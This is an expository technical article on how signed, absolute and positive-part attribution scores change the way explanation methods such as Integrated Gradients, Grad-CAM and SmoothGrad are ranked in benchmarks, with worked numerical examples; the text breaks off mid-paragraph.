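# Absolute or signed attribution scores in the evaluation of explanation methods

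## Attribution scores, their sign, and how benchmarks rank methods

An attribution method explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model by giving each input feature, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a film review, a number called its attribution score. The scores for one input, arranged in the shape of that input, form an attribution map, which for images is usually shown as a heatmap. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, describe the usual colouring, with red for features that contribute positively to the output and blue for features that suppress it.

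Many such methods exist, and they often produce different maps for the same prediction. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, tested 23 of them on image classifiers. Before ranking the methods on a benchmark, researchers often drop the minus signs from the scores, and this can change which method comes first.

### Four basic methods

Let $x = (x_1, \dots, x_n)$ be the input, where $x_i$ is the value of feature $i$, and let $s_i$ be the attribution score of that feature. Let $f(x)$ be the model's output for the class being explained. In a classifier, $f(x)$ is usually the logit, the model's score for a class before the softmax function turns all the class scores into probabilities. The partial derivative $\partial f(x)/\partial x_i$ measures how fast the output rises or falls when $x_i$ alone increases slightly.

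The plain gradient takes the derivative itself as the score:

$$s_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) built "saliency maps" for image classifiers from the gradient. They reasoned from a linear model, in which the output is a weighted sum of the pixels and the magnitude of a pixel's weight defines its importance. Each pixel's score in their maps is therefore $|\partial f(x)/\partial x_i|$ or, for a colour image, the largest such value among the pixel's colour channels. The absolute value was part of the method's original definition.

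Gradient times input multiplies the derivative by the value of the feature:

$$s_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, explain gradient times input as a first-order Taylor approximation, which uses the slope at $x$ to estimate how the output would change if the input dropped to zero. Multiplying by the input can reverse the ranking of the inputs even when every number is positive. Ancona and colleagues imagine a model that predicts capital after ten years as $1.05x_1 + 10x_2$, for investments of 100,000 dollars in $x_1$ and 1,000 dollars in $x_2$. The plain gradient gives 1.05 and 10, which ranks the second investment first because an extra dollar would earn most there. Gradient times input gives 105,000 and 10,000, which ranks the first investment first because most of the final capital came from it.

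Both formulas look at the slope in one place only, and the slope there may be zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which climbs from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the derivative is zero, so the only feature in the model gets a score of zero, although the output would be 0 instead of 1 without it. Their own method, Integrated Gradients (IG), adds up the derivatives along a straight line that leads to the input from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for missing information:

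$$s_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\alpha$ is the position on the line, from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input, and the derivative is taken at that position. For images the baseline is often black, and for text it can be a vector of zeros. Software approximates the integral with about 20 to 300 gradient computations. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, IG gives the feature a score of 1.

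That 1 equals the whole difference between the two outputs, as a general property of IG requires. The property is completeness:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) states that completeness "grounds the meaning of the magnitude and sign of attributions." Under completeness, the scores add up to a fixed total, so a score of −2 means that the method attributes to the feature a two-unit decrease in the output relative to the baseline. The plain gradient's scores can't be read this way, because they are rates of change and need not add up to any particular total.

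Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, score regions of an image instead of single pixels. Their method works on a late convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of activation maps, each a small grid of numbers that records where in the image the layer has detected some pattern. Let $A^k_{uv}$ be the value of activation map $k$ at grid position $(u,v)$, and let $Z$ be the number of positions in the grid. Grad-CAM first computes a weight $w_k$ for each activation map, then a score $s_{uv}$ for each position:

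$$w_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad s_{uv} = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A^k_{uv}\Big)$$

The weight is the average gradient of the class score with respect to that activation map. The resulting grid is coarse (14 by 14 for the VGG image classifier), and software enlarges it to the size of the image. Taking the maximum with zero (a ReLU) removes every negative value. Selvaraju and colleagues wanted to keep only features with a positive influence on the class and expected negative positions to belong to other objects in the image. They report that without this step the maps sometimes highlighted more than the desired class and located objects less well.

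### Strength and direction

Signed scores are attribution scores as a method computes them, including their sign; many papers call them raw or original. Absolute scores, $|s_i|$, keep only the size. The positive part, $\max(0, s_i)$, replaces negative scores with zero. The published forms of the basic methods differ in which scores they return. Saliency maps contain absolute scores, Grad-CAM returns the positive part, and gradient times input and IG return signed scores.

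An absolute attribution score measures how strongly a feature affects the prediction. A signed score also shows the direction of the effect, but much of this information is lost when features are sorted from the highest score to the lowest. The sorted list runs from the strongest support for the class to the strongest opposition, so a feature with no effect ranks above one that counts heavily against the class. The positive part of a signed score measures the strength of support and treats opposing features as if they were irrelevant.

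The model $f = 3a - 2b + 0.5c + d$ illustrates the difference. With all four inputs at 1 and a baseline of 0, IG gives $a$ a score of 3, $b$ −2, $c$ 0.5 and $d$ 1. The example doesn't depend on choosing IG, because Ancona and colleagues prove that gradient times input, IG and several related methods coincide on linear models. The plain gradient also gives the same scores here, since every input is 1.

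| Feature | Signed score | Absolute score | Positive part |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| b | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| c | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum | 2.5 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

The signed order is $a, d, c, b$ and the absolute order is $a, b, d, c$. Feature $b$ moves from last place to second, so the top two features are $a$ and $d$ by signed score but $a$ and $b$ by absolute score. Both orders are correct, but for different questions. Only the signed scores satisfy completeness, because their sum of 2.5 equals the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. The absolute scores sum to 6.5, a value the model cannot reach with any combination of its four inputs switched on or off.

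Real inputs contain features like $b$. When Ancona and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring pixels first from an image of a handwritten digit, the output for the correct class went up. On Inception V3, a much larger image classifier, they found that all the gradient-based methods they tested predicted the sign poorly. A minus sign in a computed map may therefore be noise, and even when it is reliable, its meaning depends on the method.

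### Testing without an answer key

Nobody knows the correct scores for an ordinary trained network's prediction, so a benchmark cannot simply compare each map with them. When a map highlights the background of a photograph, the method may be at fault, or the model may really rely on the background. Sundararajan and colleagues faced this ambiguity with a picture of a cabbage butterfly, where IG also gave high scores to pixels on the leaf. They could not think of an empirical test that separated a method's faults from the model's faults or from side effects of altering the data. Judging maps by eye does not solve the problem because, as Ancona and colleagues object, people favour maps that match their own expectations. Even full knowledge of the function may not determine the correct scores. For $f = \min(x_1, x_2)$ with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, IG gives the entire output of 1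 to $x_1$, while the Shapley–Shubik method, which averages over the orders in which features can switch from baseline to input, gives each feature one half. Both answers satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one over the other "somewhat subjective".

Benchmarks therefore measure something that good scores should predict, or they create cases in which part of the answer is known. Incremental deletion removes features in order of their scores and tracks the model's output. Single deletion removes one feature or patch at a time and correlates the change in output with the scores. A retraining benchmark removes features by score throughout the dataset, retrains the model and measures its accuracy. Sensitivity-n, which Ancona and colleagues introduced, removes random sets of *n* features and correlates the change in output with the sum of each set's scores. Localisation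 tests check whether high scores fall on an image region that people have marked. In the pointing game, for example, a map counts as a hit if its highest point lies on the labelled object. Controlled tests use synthetic data or specially built models, so that the designers know which features matter. A planted-trigger test trains a model to switch its prediction when a pattern is present and checks whether the scores identify that pattern. *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024) presents one such test, BackX. Randomisation tests scramble the model's weights or its training labels and check whether the maps change.

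These tests can disagree. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) examines cases where two criteria meant to measure how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behaviour rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Rankings can also depend on the settings of a single test. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) argues that deletion rankings are highly sensitive to the values that replace the removed features.

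### What a published ranking compares

Many benchmarks start by ranking features by importance, but papers differ in how they derive that ranking from signed scores. Simonyan and colleagues measured importance by the magnitude of the score. *Back to the Baseline* defines an attribution method as a function that returns one score per input dimension, with a higher score indicating greater importance. In the four-feature example, $b$ is the second most important feature under the magnitude rule but the least important under the other, behind $c$, whose effect on the output is a quarter as large. Descriptions of test procedures have the same ambiguity. *Learn to Rank* (2026) uses a common pair of tests, one of which removes the most-attributed regions of an image first and the other the least-attributed. The least-attributed feature in the example is $b$ if the scores are signed and $c$ if they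 are absolute.

A published ranking therefore depends on both the methods and how the sign of their scores is treated, and that treatment can vary within a single comparison. Shrikumar and colleagues compare three kinds of map: the absolute gradient, the positive part of gradient times input, and the positive part of DeepLIFT, their own method, which measures each neuron's activation against its activation on a baseline input. If the gradient map looks messier than the other two, a reader cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the method and how much from the removal of negative scores.

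Some metrics build in the choice between absolute and signed scores. *AttributionLab* (2023), a controlled test, computes precision and recall from the absolute values of the scores, so reversing every sign in a map would not change its results. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) describes faithfulness measures that rank only the features with positive scores, which would leave $b$ out of the test in the example. The choice may also depend on the model. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) measures how closely several methods agree in ranking features. For one of its two classifiers, a small neural network, it uses absolute scores on the ground that the raw saliency there has no direction.

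Yang and colleagues note that absolute and signed scores are both common and produce different explanations. When ranking nine methods, they tried both kinds of score on each, then chose absolute scores for the gradient-based methods and signed scores for the CAM-based and integration-based ones. Hesse and colleagues instead evaluated the signed and absolute versions of a method as separate methods. The signed version often did better on their single-deletion benchmark, contrary to earlier findings, while the absolute versions of the same methods did better under incremental deletion.

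## What a minus sign means in gradient, CAM and integration methods

A negative score means something different in each of the three families. In a plain gradient map, it means the class score would fall if the pixel's value rose slightly. In an IG map, it means the pixel's present value lowers the class score compared with its baseline value. In a Grad-CAM map, it marks a region whose patterns count against the class, but the method's final step removes negative scores.

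### The plain gradient

Pixel values usually represent brightness, so a negative gradient means that making the pixel slightly darker would raise the class score. The pixel may still be important evidence for the class.

A detector might recognise a ball only by its contrast with the background. Let $p$ be the brightness of the ball and $q$ the brightness of the background, both on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and let the output be $f = |p - q|$. A dark ball on a light background, with $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.9$, gives an output of 0.7. Making the ball lighter would reduce the contrast, so the ball's gradient is −1 and the background's is +1. If the two brightnesses are swapped, the output stays at 0.7, but the ball's gradient becomes +1 and the background's −1. The ball is equally useful in both pictures, and only the size of its gradient reflects this.

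In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that absolute gradients produced clearer pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One possible explanation they gave is that many recognition tasks don't depend on an object's colour or lighting, so the direction of the gradient varies with the context. A ball, for example, can be dark or white. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that are always white on black, they read positive gradients as a positive signal for the class. Negative gradients can be informative there too. A blank pixel in the gap that separates a 3 from an 8 should have a negative gradient for the class "3", because ink there would make the digit look more like an 8.

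These remarks come from a discussion of how to turn scores into colours. Smilkov and colleagues judged their maps by eye and concluded that the benefit of taking absolute gradients depends on the dataset. Yang and colleagues later cited the ImageNet observation as agreeing with their own measurements on gradient-based methods.

A gradient can also be negative only because of details in the image that are too small to see. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives for a single pixel while changing a photograph so slightly that the first and last versions looked identical. The network classified every version correctly, yet the derivatives changed significantly. Their method, SmoothGrad, therefore adds random noise to many copies of the image and averages their gradients.

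*Guided AbsoluteGrad* (Huang and Liu, 2024) sorts the conflicting published views on negative gradients into three groups: they are not evidence for the class, their meaning depends on the data, or they help to show what matters for the class. The first group includes Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it computes the gradient, but also Grad-CAM and XRAI, a method based on IG. Part of the conflict therefore arises because different quantities are given the same name. The negative values that Grad-CAM discards are weighted sums of activations, and the arguments for discarding them do not apply to a pixel's gradient.

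### Gradient times input and the zero point

Gradient times input measures a pixel's contribution to the output, and that contribution depends on which pixel value counts as zero.

With black as zero, the dark ball's score is $0.2 \times (-1) = -0.2$ and the light background's is $0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. For many image classifiers, however, software first subtracts the dataset's average brightness from each image. If that average is 0.5, the ball's value becomes −0.3 and the background's 0.4. Their contrast and the model's output are both still 0.7, and the gradients are still −1 and +1, but the ball's score is now $(-0.3) \times (-1) = 0.3$. The score has changed sign although the picture, the prediction and the model's behaviour are the same.

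For a dataset mean of $\mu_i$ at pixel $i$, the score after subtraction is

$$s_i = (x_i - \mu_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the original brightness. Every pixel with a brightness between zero and the mean changes sign, provided its gradient isn't zero. Software often also divides the result by the dataset's standard deviation, but this has no effect on the score, because the gradient changes by the inverse factor and the two changes cancel.

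The choice of zero point also determines which pixels always score zero. Smilkov and colleagues note that if black is zero, a black ball on a white background can never appear in the map, however much the classifier relies on it. Subtracting the mean shifts the problem to pixels of average brightness. Taking absolute values does not help in either case, because the score is exactly zero.

### Integrated Gradients and the baseline

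In IG, the baseline is an explicit choice, and the sign of a score belongs to a comparison between two images. For the contrast detector, the gradients are constant along the line from any evenly coloured baseline to the picture, which makes the scores easy to calculate:

| Method | Dark ball (0.2) | Light ground (0.9) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| IG, black baseline | −0.2 | +0.9 | 0.7 |
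| IG, mid-grey baseline | +0.3 | +0.4 | 0.7 |
| IG, white baseline | +0.8 | −0.1 | 0.7 |

The scores in each of the three IG rows sum to 0.7, as completeness requires, because the output is 0.7 for the picture and 0 for a uniform baseline. With a black baseline, the ball's score is negative because a ball of brightness 0.2 stands out less from the light ground than a black ball would. With a white baseline, the ball's score is positive because its darkness creates the contrast, and the ground has a small negative score because it is slightly darker than white. Each sign is correct for the baseline used, but the sign is not a fixed property of the ball.

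A pixel that has the same value in the input and the baseline always scores zero. Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, point out that nearly 80 per cent of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black, so with a black baseline most of the map is zero whatever the network has learned. They object to taking absolute IG scores because this merges pixels that raised the output with pixels that lowered it, and they recommend showing them in separate colour channels. The objection is sound as long as the viewer knows the baseline, since a viewer who doesn't could misread the dark ball's negative score as "this isn't a ball".

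The IG score of a feature can have the opposite sign to its gradient. Take $f(x) = \min(x, 2 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then falls. At $x = 1.5$ the gradient is −1, because a further increase would lower the output. With a baseline of 0, the IG score is 0.5, because the output is still higher than at the baseline.

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that this kind of conflict is unavoidable in general. They consider piecewise linear models, such as ReLU networks, and two reasonable requirements for an attribution map. The first is that the scores depend only on the linear piece that contains the input, as gradients do. The second is completeness, which they define more broadly than usual, as being able to recover the output from the map and the input, or the difference in outputs if the method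 uses a baseline. No map can meet both requirements for every such model, because a linear function of $n$ features has $n$ weights and a constant, and a map has only $n$ scores to describe these $n + 1$ numbers.

Srinivas and Fleuret give an example in which the output is $x_1 + 3x_2$ when both features are at most 1 and $3x_1 + x_2$ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), IG gives the features scores of 10 and 6 at the point (4, 4), but 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5). The second feature ranks first at (1.5, 1.5), although the model is three times as sensitive to the first feature at both points. They call this result counter-intuitive, but it is what a measure of contribution should give, because the part of the path where the second feature has the larger weight is a larger share of the path to (1.5, 1.5).

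### When positive and negative contributions cancel

An IG score of zero can also hide two effects of equal size. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, give the example $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, explained at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). On the straight line between these points, both features always have the same value $\alpha$. The two derivatives are therefore

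$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = 2(\alpha - \alpha) = 0, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = -2(\alpha - \alpha) = 0$$

at every point, and both features score zero. Completeness holds, because the output is zero at both ends. Yet resetting either feature to 0 on its own would raise the output from 0 to 1.

Expanding the square to $x_1^2 - 2x_1x_2 + x_2^2$ shows what has cancelled. The first term gives $x_1$ a score of 1, and the last gives $x_2$ a score of 1. IG splits the middle term, which equals −2, equally between the features. Each feature receives 1 for its own effect and −1 for its part in the interaction, and taking the absolute value of their sum cannot recover either number.

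Cai and colleagues suggest averaging over several paths that leave the straight line, but in this example that works only with absolute scores. If $x_1$ changes first, the output goes up by 1 and then down by 1 when $x_2$ changes, so the scores are 1 and −1. In the other order they are −1 and 1. The average signed score is again zero for both features, while the average absolute score is 1 for each. Adding random noise to the points on the line, as Smoothed Integrated Gradients does, also leaves the expected signed scores at zero here, because the derivatives are linear and the noise averages out.

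Cancellation may matter in practice. Cai and colleagues found that IG did about as badly as random scores on Swin Transformer, an image classifier. They name two possible causes, cancellation and a long flat stretch on the path where the gradients carry little information. The smoothed version of IG did better, which is consistent with cancellation but doesn't establish it, since noise could help for other reasons.

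### Grad-CAM's final step

Grad-CAM works with the activations of a late layer, so its signs do not refer to brightness. If a detector in that layer responds to both dark and light balls, both can receive a positive score. Selvaraju and colleagues use activations taken after a ReLU, which can't be negative. A negative total at some position must therefore come from activation maps with negative weights, whose patterns lower the class score on average.

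Suppose a photograph shows a cat and a dog, and the layer has two activation maps. For the class "cat", the first map has a weight of 0.5 and responds mostly to cats, and the second has a weight of −0.8 and responds mostly to dogs. At a position on the cat, where the activations are 4 and 1, the weighted sum is $2 - 0.8 = 1.2$. At a position on the dog, where they are 1 and 3, it is $0.5 - 2.4 = -1.9$. The final ReLU keeps the 1.2 and sets the −1.9 to zero.

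Taking the absolute value of this finished map changes nothing, because it has no negative scores left. Taking the absolute value instead of applying the ReLU would give the dog a score of 1.9 and rank it above the cat in an explanation of the class "cat". A report that Grad-CAM gives the same result with signed and absolute scores is therefore informative only if the researchers removed the ReLU first, as Yang and colleagues did in their comparison.

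Selvaraju and colleagues also use the discarded values, in a counterfactual version of Grad-CAM that reverses the sign of the gradients before computing the weights. In the example, the cat's position then scores −1.2, which the ReLU sets to zero, and the dog's scores 1.9. The new map highlights the regions whose removal would make the model more confident that the picture shows a cat. Together, the two maps contain all the information in the signed scores. A single map of absolute values would not distinguish evidence for the class from evidence against it.

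### FullGrad and its bias terms

Yang and colleagues count FullGrad, the method of Srinivas and Fleuret, as CAM-based because it also enlarges maps from inside the network. Its scores are built differently, however. A neuron in a network adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, called its bias. For a network with ReLU units, Srinivas and Fleuret show that the output splits exactly into a part for the inputs and a part for the biases:

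$$f(x) = \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \sum_j b_j\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_j}$$

Here $b_j$ is the bias of neuron $j$. In the flat example, $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, the input gets a score of 0 and the leading constant 1 gets a score of 1, which accounts for the whole output without a baseline.

The sign of a bias term depends on whether the neuron supports or opposes the class and whether its bias is positive or negative. A negative bias acts as a threshold that the input must overcome, and it produces a negative term even when the neuron supports the class. Srinivas and Fleuret also count constants from normalisation layers as biases and observe that these are often much larger than the ordinary ones. Negative values in a FullGrad map can therefore reflect how a network stores its constants, even when the image contains no evidence against the class. This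 may be why Yang and colleagues found that the better choice between signed and absolute scores varied across datasets for FullGrad but made little difference for Grad-CAM. They attribute the variation to the bias gradients.

As published, FullGrad takes absolute values before adding its maps together. It starts with the map of gradient times input and a map of bias terms for every channel of every convolutional layer. It takes the absolute value of each map, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, enlarges it to the size of the image and then adds all the maps. If one channel contributes 2 and another −2 at the same position, the signed sum is 0, and so is its absolute value. Taking absolute values first gives 4, before any rescaling. Srinivas and Fleuret report that this procedure produced the sharpest maps, because each channel can mark a position as important independently of the others.

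FullGrad's final map has no negative scores, so taking the absolute value again would change nothing, as with Grad-CAM. However, FullGrad counts evidence against the class as importance, while Grad-CAM discards it. Comparing signed and absolute FullGrad requires a version without the inner absolute value, so the results do not describe the published method.

*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, notes that FullGrad satisfies completeness in theory, splitting the output exactly, but not in practice, because the software leaves out the biases of the fully connected layers and enlarges the maps. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge that the map is only an approximation, and they tested the effect of the absolute value. In one task, they tried to turn an image of an 8 into a 3 by removing the pixels that supported "8" and opposed "3". A version of FullGrad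 without the absolute value and the rescaling did better on this task, but worse on their pixel-removal and retraining tests. They advise practitioners to choose the processing according to the measure that matters for their application.

### Logits and probabilities

The sign of a score also depends on which output the method explains. A class's probability, unlike its logit, depends on the support for every other class. Suppose that a classifier has two classes with equal logits, so that each has a probability of 0.50. A feature then appears that adds 1 to the logit of class A and 2 to the logit of class B. The probability of class A becomes

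$$\frac{e^{1}}{e^{1} + e^{2}} \approx 0.27$$

The feature contributes +1 to the logit of class A and about −0.23 to its probability. Both signs are right.

Cai and colleagues call such a feature a weak positive contributor. Let $c_y$ be what the feature adds to the logit of the class being explained, and $c_k$ what it adds to the logit of another class $k$. The feature is a weak positive contributor if

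$$1 < e^{c_y} < \sum_{k \neq y} q_k\, e^{c_k}$$

where $q_k$ is the probability of class $k$ without the feature, given that the answer is not class $y$. The first inequality means that the feature raises the class's own logit. The second means that it helps the rivals more, on a weighted average. In the two-class example, the three numbers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39.

With more than two classes, the sign of a feature's effect on a class's probability can depend on the rest of the image. Suppose a feature adds 1 to the logit of class A, 2 to that of class B and nothing to that of class C. This multiplies their exponentiated logits by about 2.72, 7.39 and 1. The feature lowers the probability of A if the average of the factors for B and C, weighted by their probabilities without the feature, exceeds 2.72. If B and C are equally likely without the feature, the average is about 4.19, so the probability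 of A falls. If the rest of the image makes C nine times as likely as B, the average is about 1.64, so the probability of A rises.

The definition concerns a feature's true contribution, so even a perfect attribution method would give a negative score to a feature with a weak positive contribution when explaining the probability. Cai and colleagues use this to show that negative scores on the object itself don't prove that a map is poor. Such pixels can hold information about the correct class, which matters when a retraining benchmark leaves them in the image. The proof assumes that a feature can be perfectly absent, which no replacement value achieves in practice.

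Absolute scores do not remove this dependence on the output. If the logits again start equal, the feature that adds 1 to class A and 2 to class B has an absolute score of 1 for the logit of class A, and so does a feature that adds 1 to both. For the probability of class A, the first feature scores 0.23 and the second scores 0, because adding the same amount to both logits leaves the probabilities unchanged.

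## Ways of removing the sign, and what each does to signal and noise

Benchmarks rarely rank the numbers that an attribution method first computes. Software usually adds several of them together first, over the colour channels of a pixel, the pixels of a patch or a set of noisy copies of the image. The absolute value can come before or after each of these additions. For any numbers $z_1, \dots, z_n$,

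$$\Big|\sum_j z_j\Big| \le \sum_j |z_j|$$

and the two sides are equal only if no two of the numbers have opposite signs. Taking the absolute value after the addition measures the size of the net effect. Taking it before the addition measures the total size of all the effects, including those that would have cancelled.

### Colour channels

A colour image has a red, a green and a blue value at each pixel, so a gradient-based method computes three scores per pixel. Let $s_{ic}$ be the score of pixel $i$ in channel $c$. At least three formulas turn these scores into one absolute score:

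$$\Big|\sum_c s_{ic}\Big|, \qquad \sum_c |s_{ic}|, \qquad \max_c |s_{ic}|$$

They can rank the same three pixels in three different orders:

| Pixel | Red, green, blue | Absolute value of sum | Sum of absolute values | Largest absolute value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5, −4, 0 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| Q | 2, 2, 2 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| R | −3, −1, 0 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Order | | Q, R, P | P, Q, R | P, R, Q |

Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value for their saliency maps. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2022) says a pixel's score can be defined as either the average or the largest absolute value, and uses the average in its benchmark.

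Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, found no consensus on how to combine the channels, so they tried ten rules, four of which set negative scores to zero first. Their network answers questions about computer-generated scenes, and a good map should highlight the object the question is about. For one measure, they took as many top-ranked pixels as the object contains and counted how many lay on it. Taking the largest absolute value across the channels worked best on this measure for every method. Another measure is the share of the map's total score that falls on the object. The best rules on that measure summed the squared channel scores, with or without setting negative scores to zero first.

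Squaring can raise that share without improving the ranking. If the object's pixels score 3 and an equal number of background pixels score 1, the object has 75 per cent of the total. After squaring, the scores are 9 and 1, and the object has 90 per cent. Arras and colleagues reported each method with the rule that suited it best, so the rule was not the same for every method.

### Noisy copies

SmoothGrad averages the gradients from $N$ noisy copies of an image. Let $g_{ik}$ be the gradient for pixel $i$ in copy $k$. The sign can disappear after the averaging or before it, through an absolute value or a square:

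$$\Big|\frac{1}{N}\sum_k g_{ik}\Big|, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_k |g_{ik}|, \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_k g_{ik}^2$$

Huang and Liu call the average of the absolute gradients AbsoluteGrad. The average of the squared gradients is SmoothGrad-Squared. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) describes it as an unpublished variant of SmoothGrad that was the default in SmoothGrad's open-source code.

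A related method, VarGrad, scores each pixel by the variance of its gradients across the copies. With four copies, the results might be:

| Pixel | Gradients in the four copies | Absolute value of average | Average absolute value | Average square | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| U | 3, −3, 3, −3 | 0 | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| V | 5, 1, 0, 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 4.25 |

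Pixel U ranks last if the absolute value is taken after averaging the gradients, and first if it is taken before. The average absolute value and the average square also rank the pixels differently, because squaring gives extra weight to pixel V's single large gradient.

The average square equals the square of the average plus the variance:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k g_{ik}^2 = \bar g_i^{\,2} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_k (g_{ik} - \bar g_i)^2$$

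where $\bar g_i$ is the ordinary SmoothGrad score. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad therefore coincide when the average gradient is zero, as Hooker and colleagues point out. They report that in many images the average gradient appeared to be much smaller than the average squared gradient, and that the two methods produced similar maps.

In a linear model, the gradient is the same for every noisy copy of the input, so VarGrad gives every feature a score of zero, however large its weight. This agrees with an analysis cited in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, which concludes that VarGrad captures higher-order derivatives and does not depend on the gradient itself.

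Whether to remove the sign before averaging depends on whether the changes between copies are noise or evidence of importance. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) attributes SmoothGrad's clearer maps to averaging, which cancels noise and keeps the main signal. On this view, pixel U is noise and its score of zero is correct. Huang and Liu assume that an important feature's gradient varies more, swinging between negative and positive. U would then be the most important of the three pixels.

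Huang and Liu also warn that absolute values may magnify features outside the target object. Their full method, Guided AbsoluteGrad, therefore multiplies each pixel's average absolute gradient by a weight. The weight is 1 if the variance of the pixel's gradients reaches a chosen percentile, such as the 85th, and otherwise equals the variance. This weighting helps only if high variance indicates importance, since it gives full weight to any background pixel whose gradient fluctuates enough.

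### Squaring and the positive part

Squaring a finished score gives the same ranking as taking its absolute value, because the larger of two absolute values also has the larger square. Hooker and colleagues make this point about squaring a single gradient map. It also applies to squaring a finished SmoothGrad map, but not to squares that are averaged afterwards.

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) nevertheless defines SmoothGrad-Squared as the square of the average, while citing Hooker and colleagues for the method. Under this definition, pixels T, U and V score 4, 0 and 2.25, so they rank T, V, U. Hooker and colleagues' definition gives them 4, 9 and 6.5, which reverses the ranking to U, V, T.

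Squaring can also rank patches differently from absolute values if the software sums the pixels afterwards. A patch with pixel scores of 3 and 0 has a smaller sum of absolute values than one with scores of 2 and 2 (3 versus 4), but a larger sum of squares (9 versus 8).

The positive part of a score is the average of the signed score and the absolute score:

$$\max(0, s_i) = \frac{s_i + |s_i|}{2}$$

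The result of setting negative scores to zero also depends on whether this is done before or after adding the channel scores. Pixel P, with channel scores of 5, −4 and 0, gets 5 if it is done before the addition and 1 if it is done after.

When a benchmark removes features from the highest score down, the positive part gives the same order as the signed scores until no features with positive scores are left. The remaining features all tie at zero, so their order depends on how the software breaks ties.

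The absolute value can even create a minus sign if it comes before a multiplication. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* writes gradient times input as

$$s_i = \Big|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\Big| \cdot x_i$$

This formula equals the absolute score when pixel values are between 0 and 1, but the two can differ in sign after software subtracts the average brightness. The dark ball in the earlier example has a value of −0.3 and a gradient of −1, so the formula gives −0.3 instead of 0.3.

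### The loss of completeness

In the four-feature example, removing the signs raises the total from 2.5, the value that completeness requires, to 6.5. In general,

$$\sum_i |s_i| = \sum_i s_i + 2\sum_i \max(0, -s_i)$$

so the absolute total exceeds the signed total by twice the amount of opposing evidence. In the example, feature $b$'s score of −2 accounts for the whole difference of 4. Adding two more features with contributions of 10 and −10 would leave the model's output and the signed total unchanged but raise the absolute total from 6.5 to 26.5.

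The absolute total also depends on how finely the input is divided. If features $a$ and $b$ count as a single feature with a score of $3 - 2 = 1$, the absolute total falls from 6.5 to 2.5, although the model and input are the same. The signed total is 2.5 either way. The absolute total for an image can therefore depend on whether the features are colour channels, pixels or patches.

Dividing every absolute score by 2.6 would restore the total of 2.5 but not the meaning of the individual scores. Feature $b$ would receive about 0.77, as if it had raised the output.

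Completeness can also be used to check the software, but only while the scores have their signs. Arras and colleagues tried between 300 and 30,000 steps for each image to approximate the IG integral. They discarded any case where the sum of the scores still differed from the change in outputs by more than 1 per cent.

### Signal and noise in a patch

A benchmark that removes whole patches needs one score for each patch. Hesse and colleagues add up the scores of the pixels inside it, or their absolute scores for the absolute version of a method. Gevaert and colleagues describe the score of an image segment as the average of its pixels' scores, but their formula averages the absolute values, which would give a different ranking.

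Suppose a patch has 100 pixels, and each pixel's score is a true contribution $\mu$ plus independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. In the signed sum, the noise partly cancels, so its standard deviation is $\sqrt{100} = 10$, while a contribution of $\mu = 0.3$ per pixel adds up to 30. The patch's sum is therefore 3 standard deviations above the average for a patch of pure noise.

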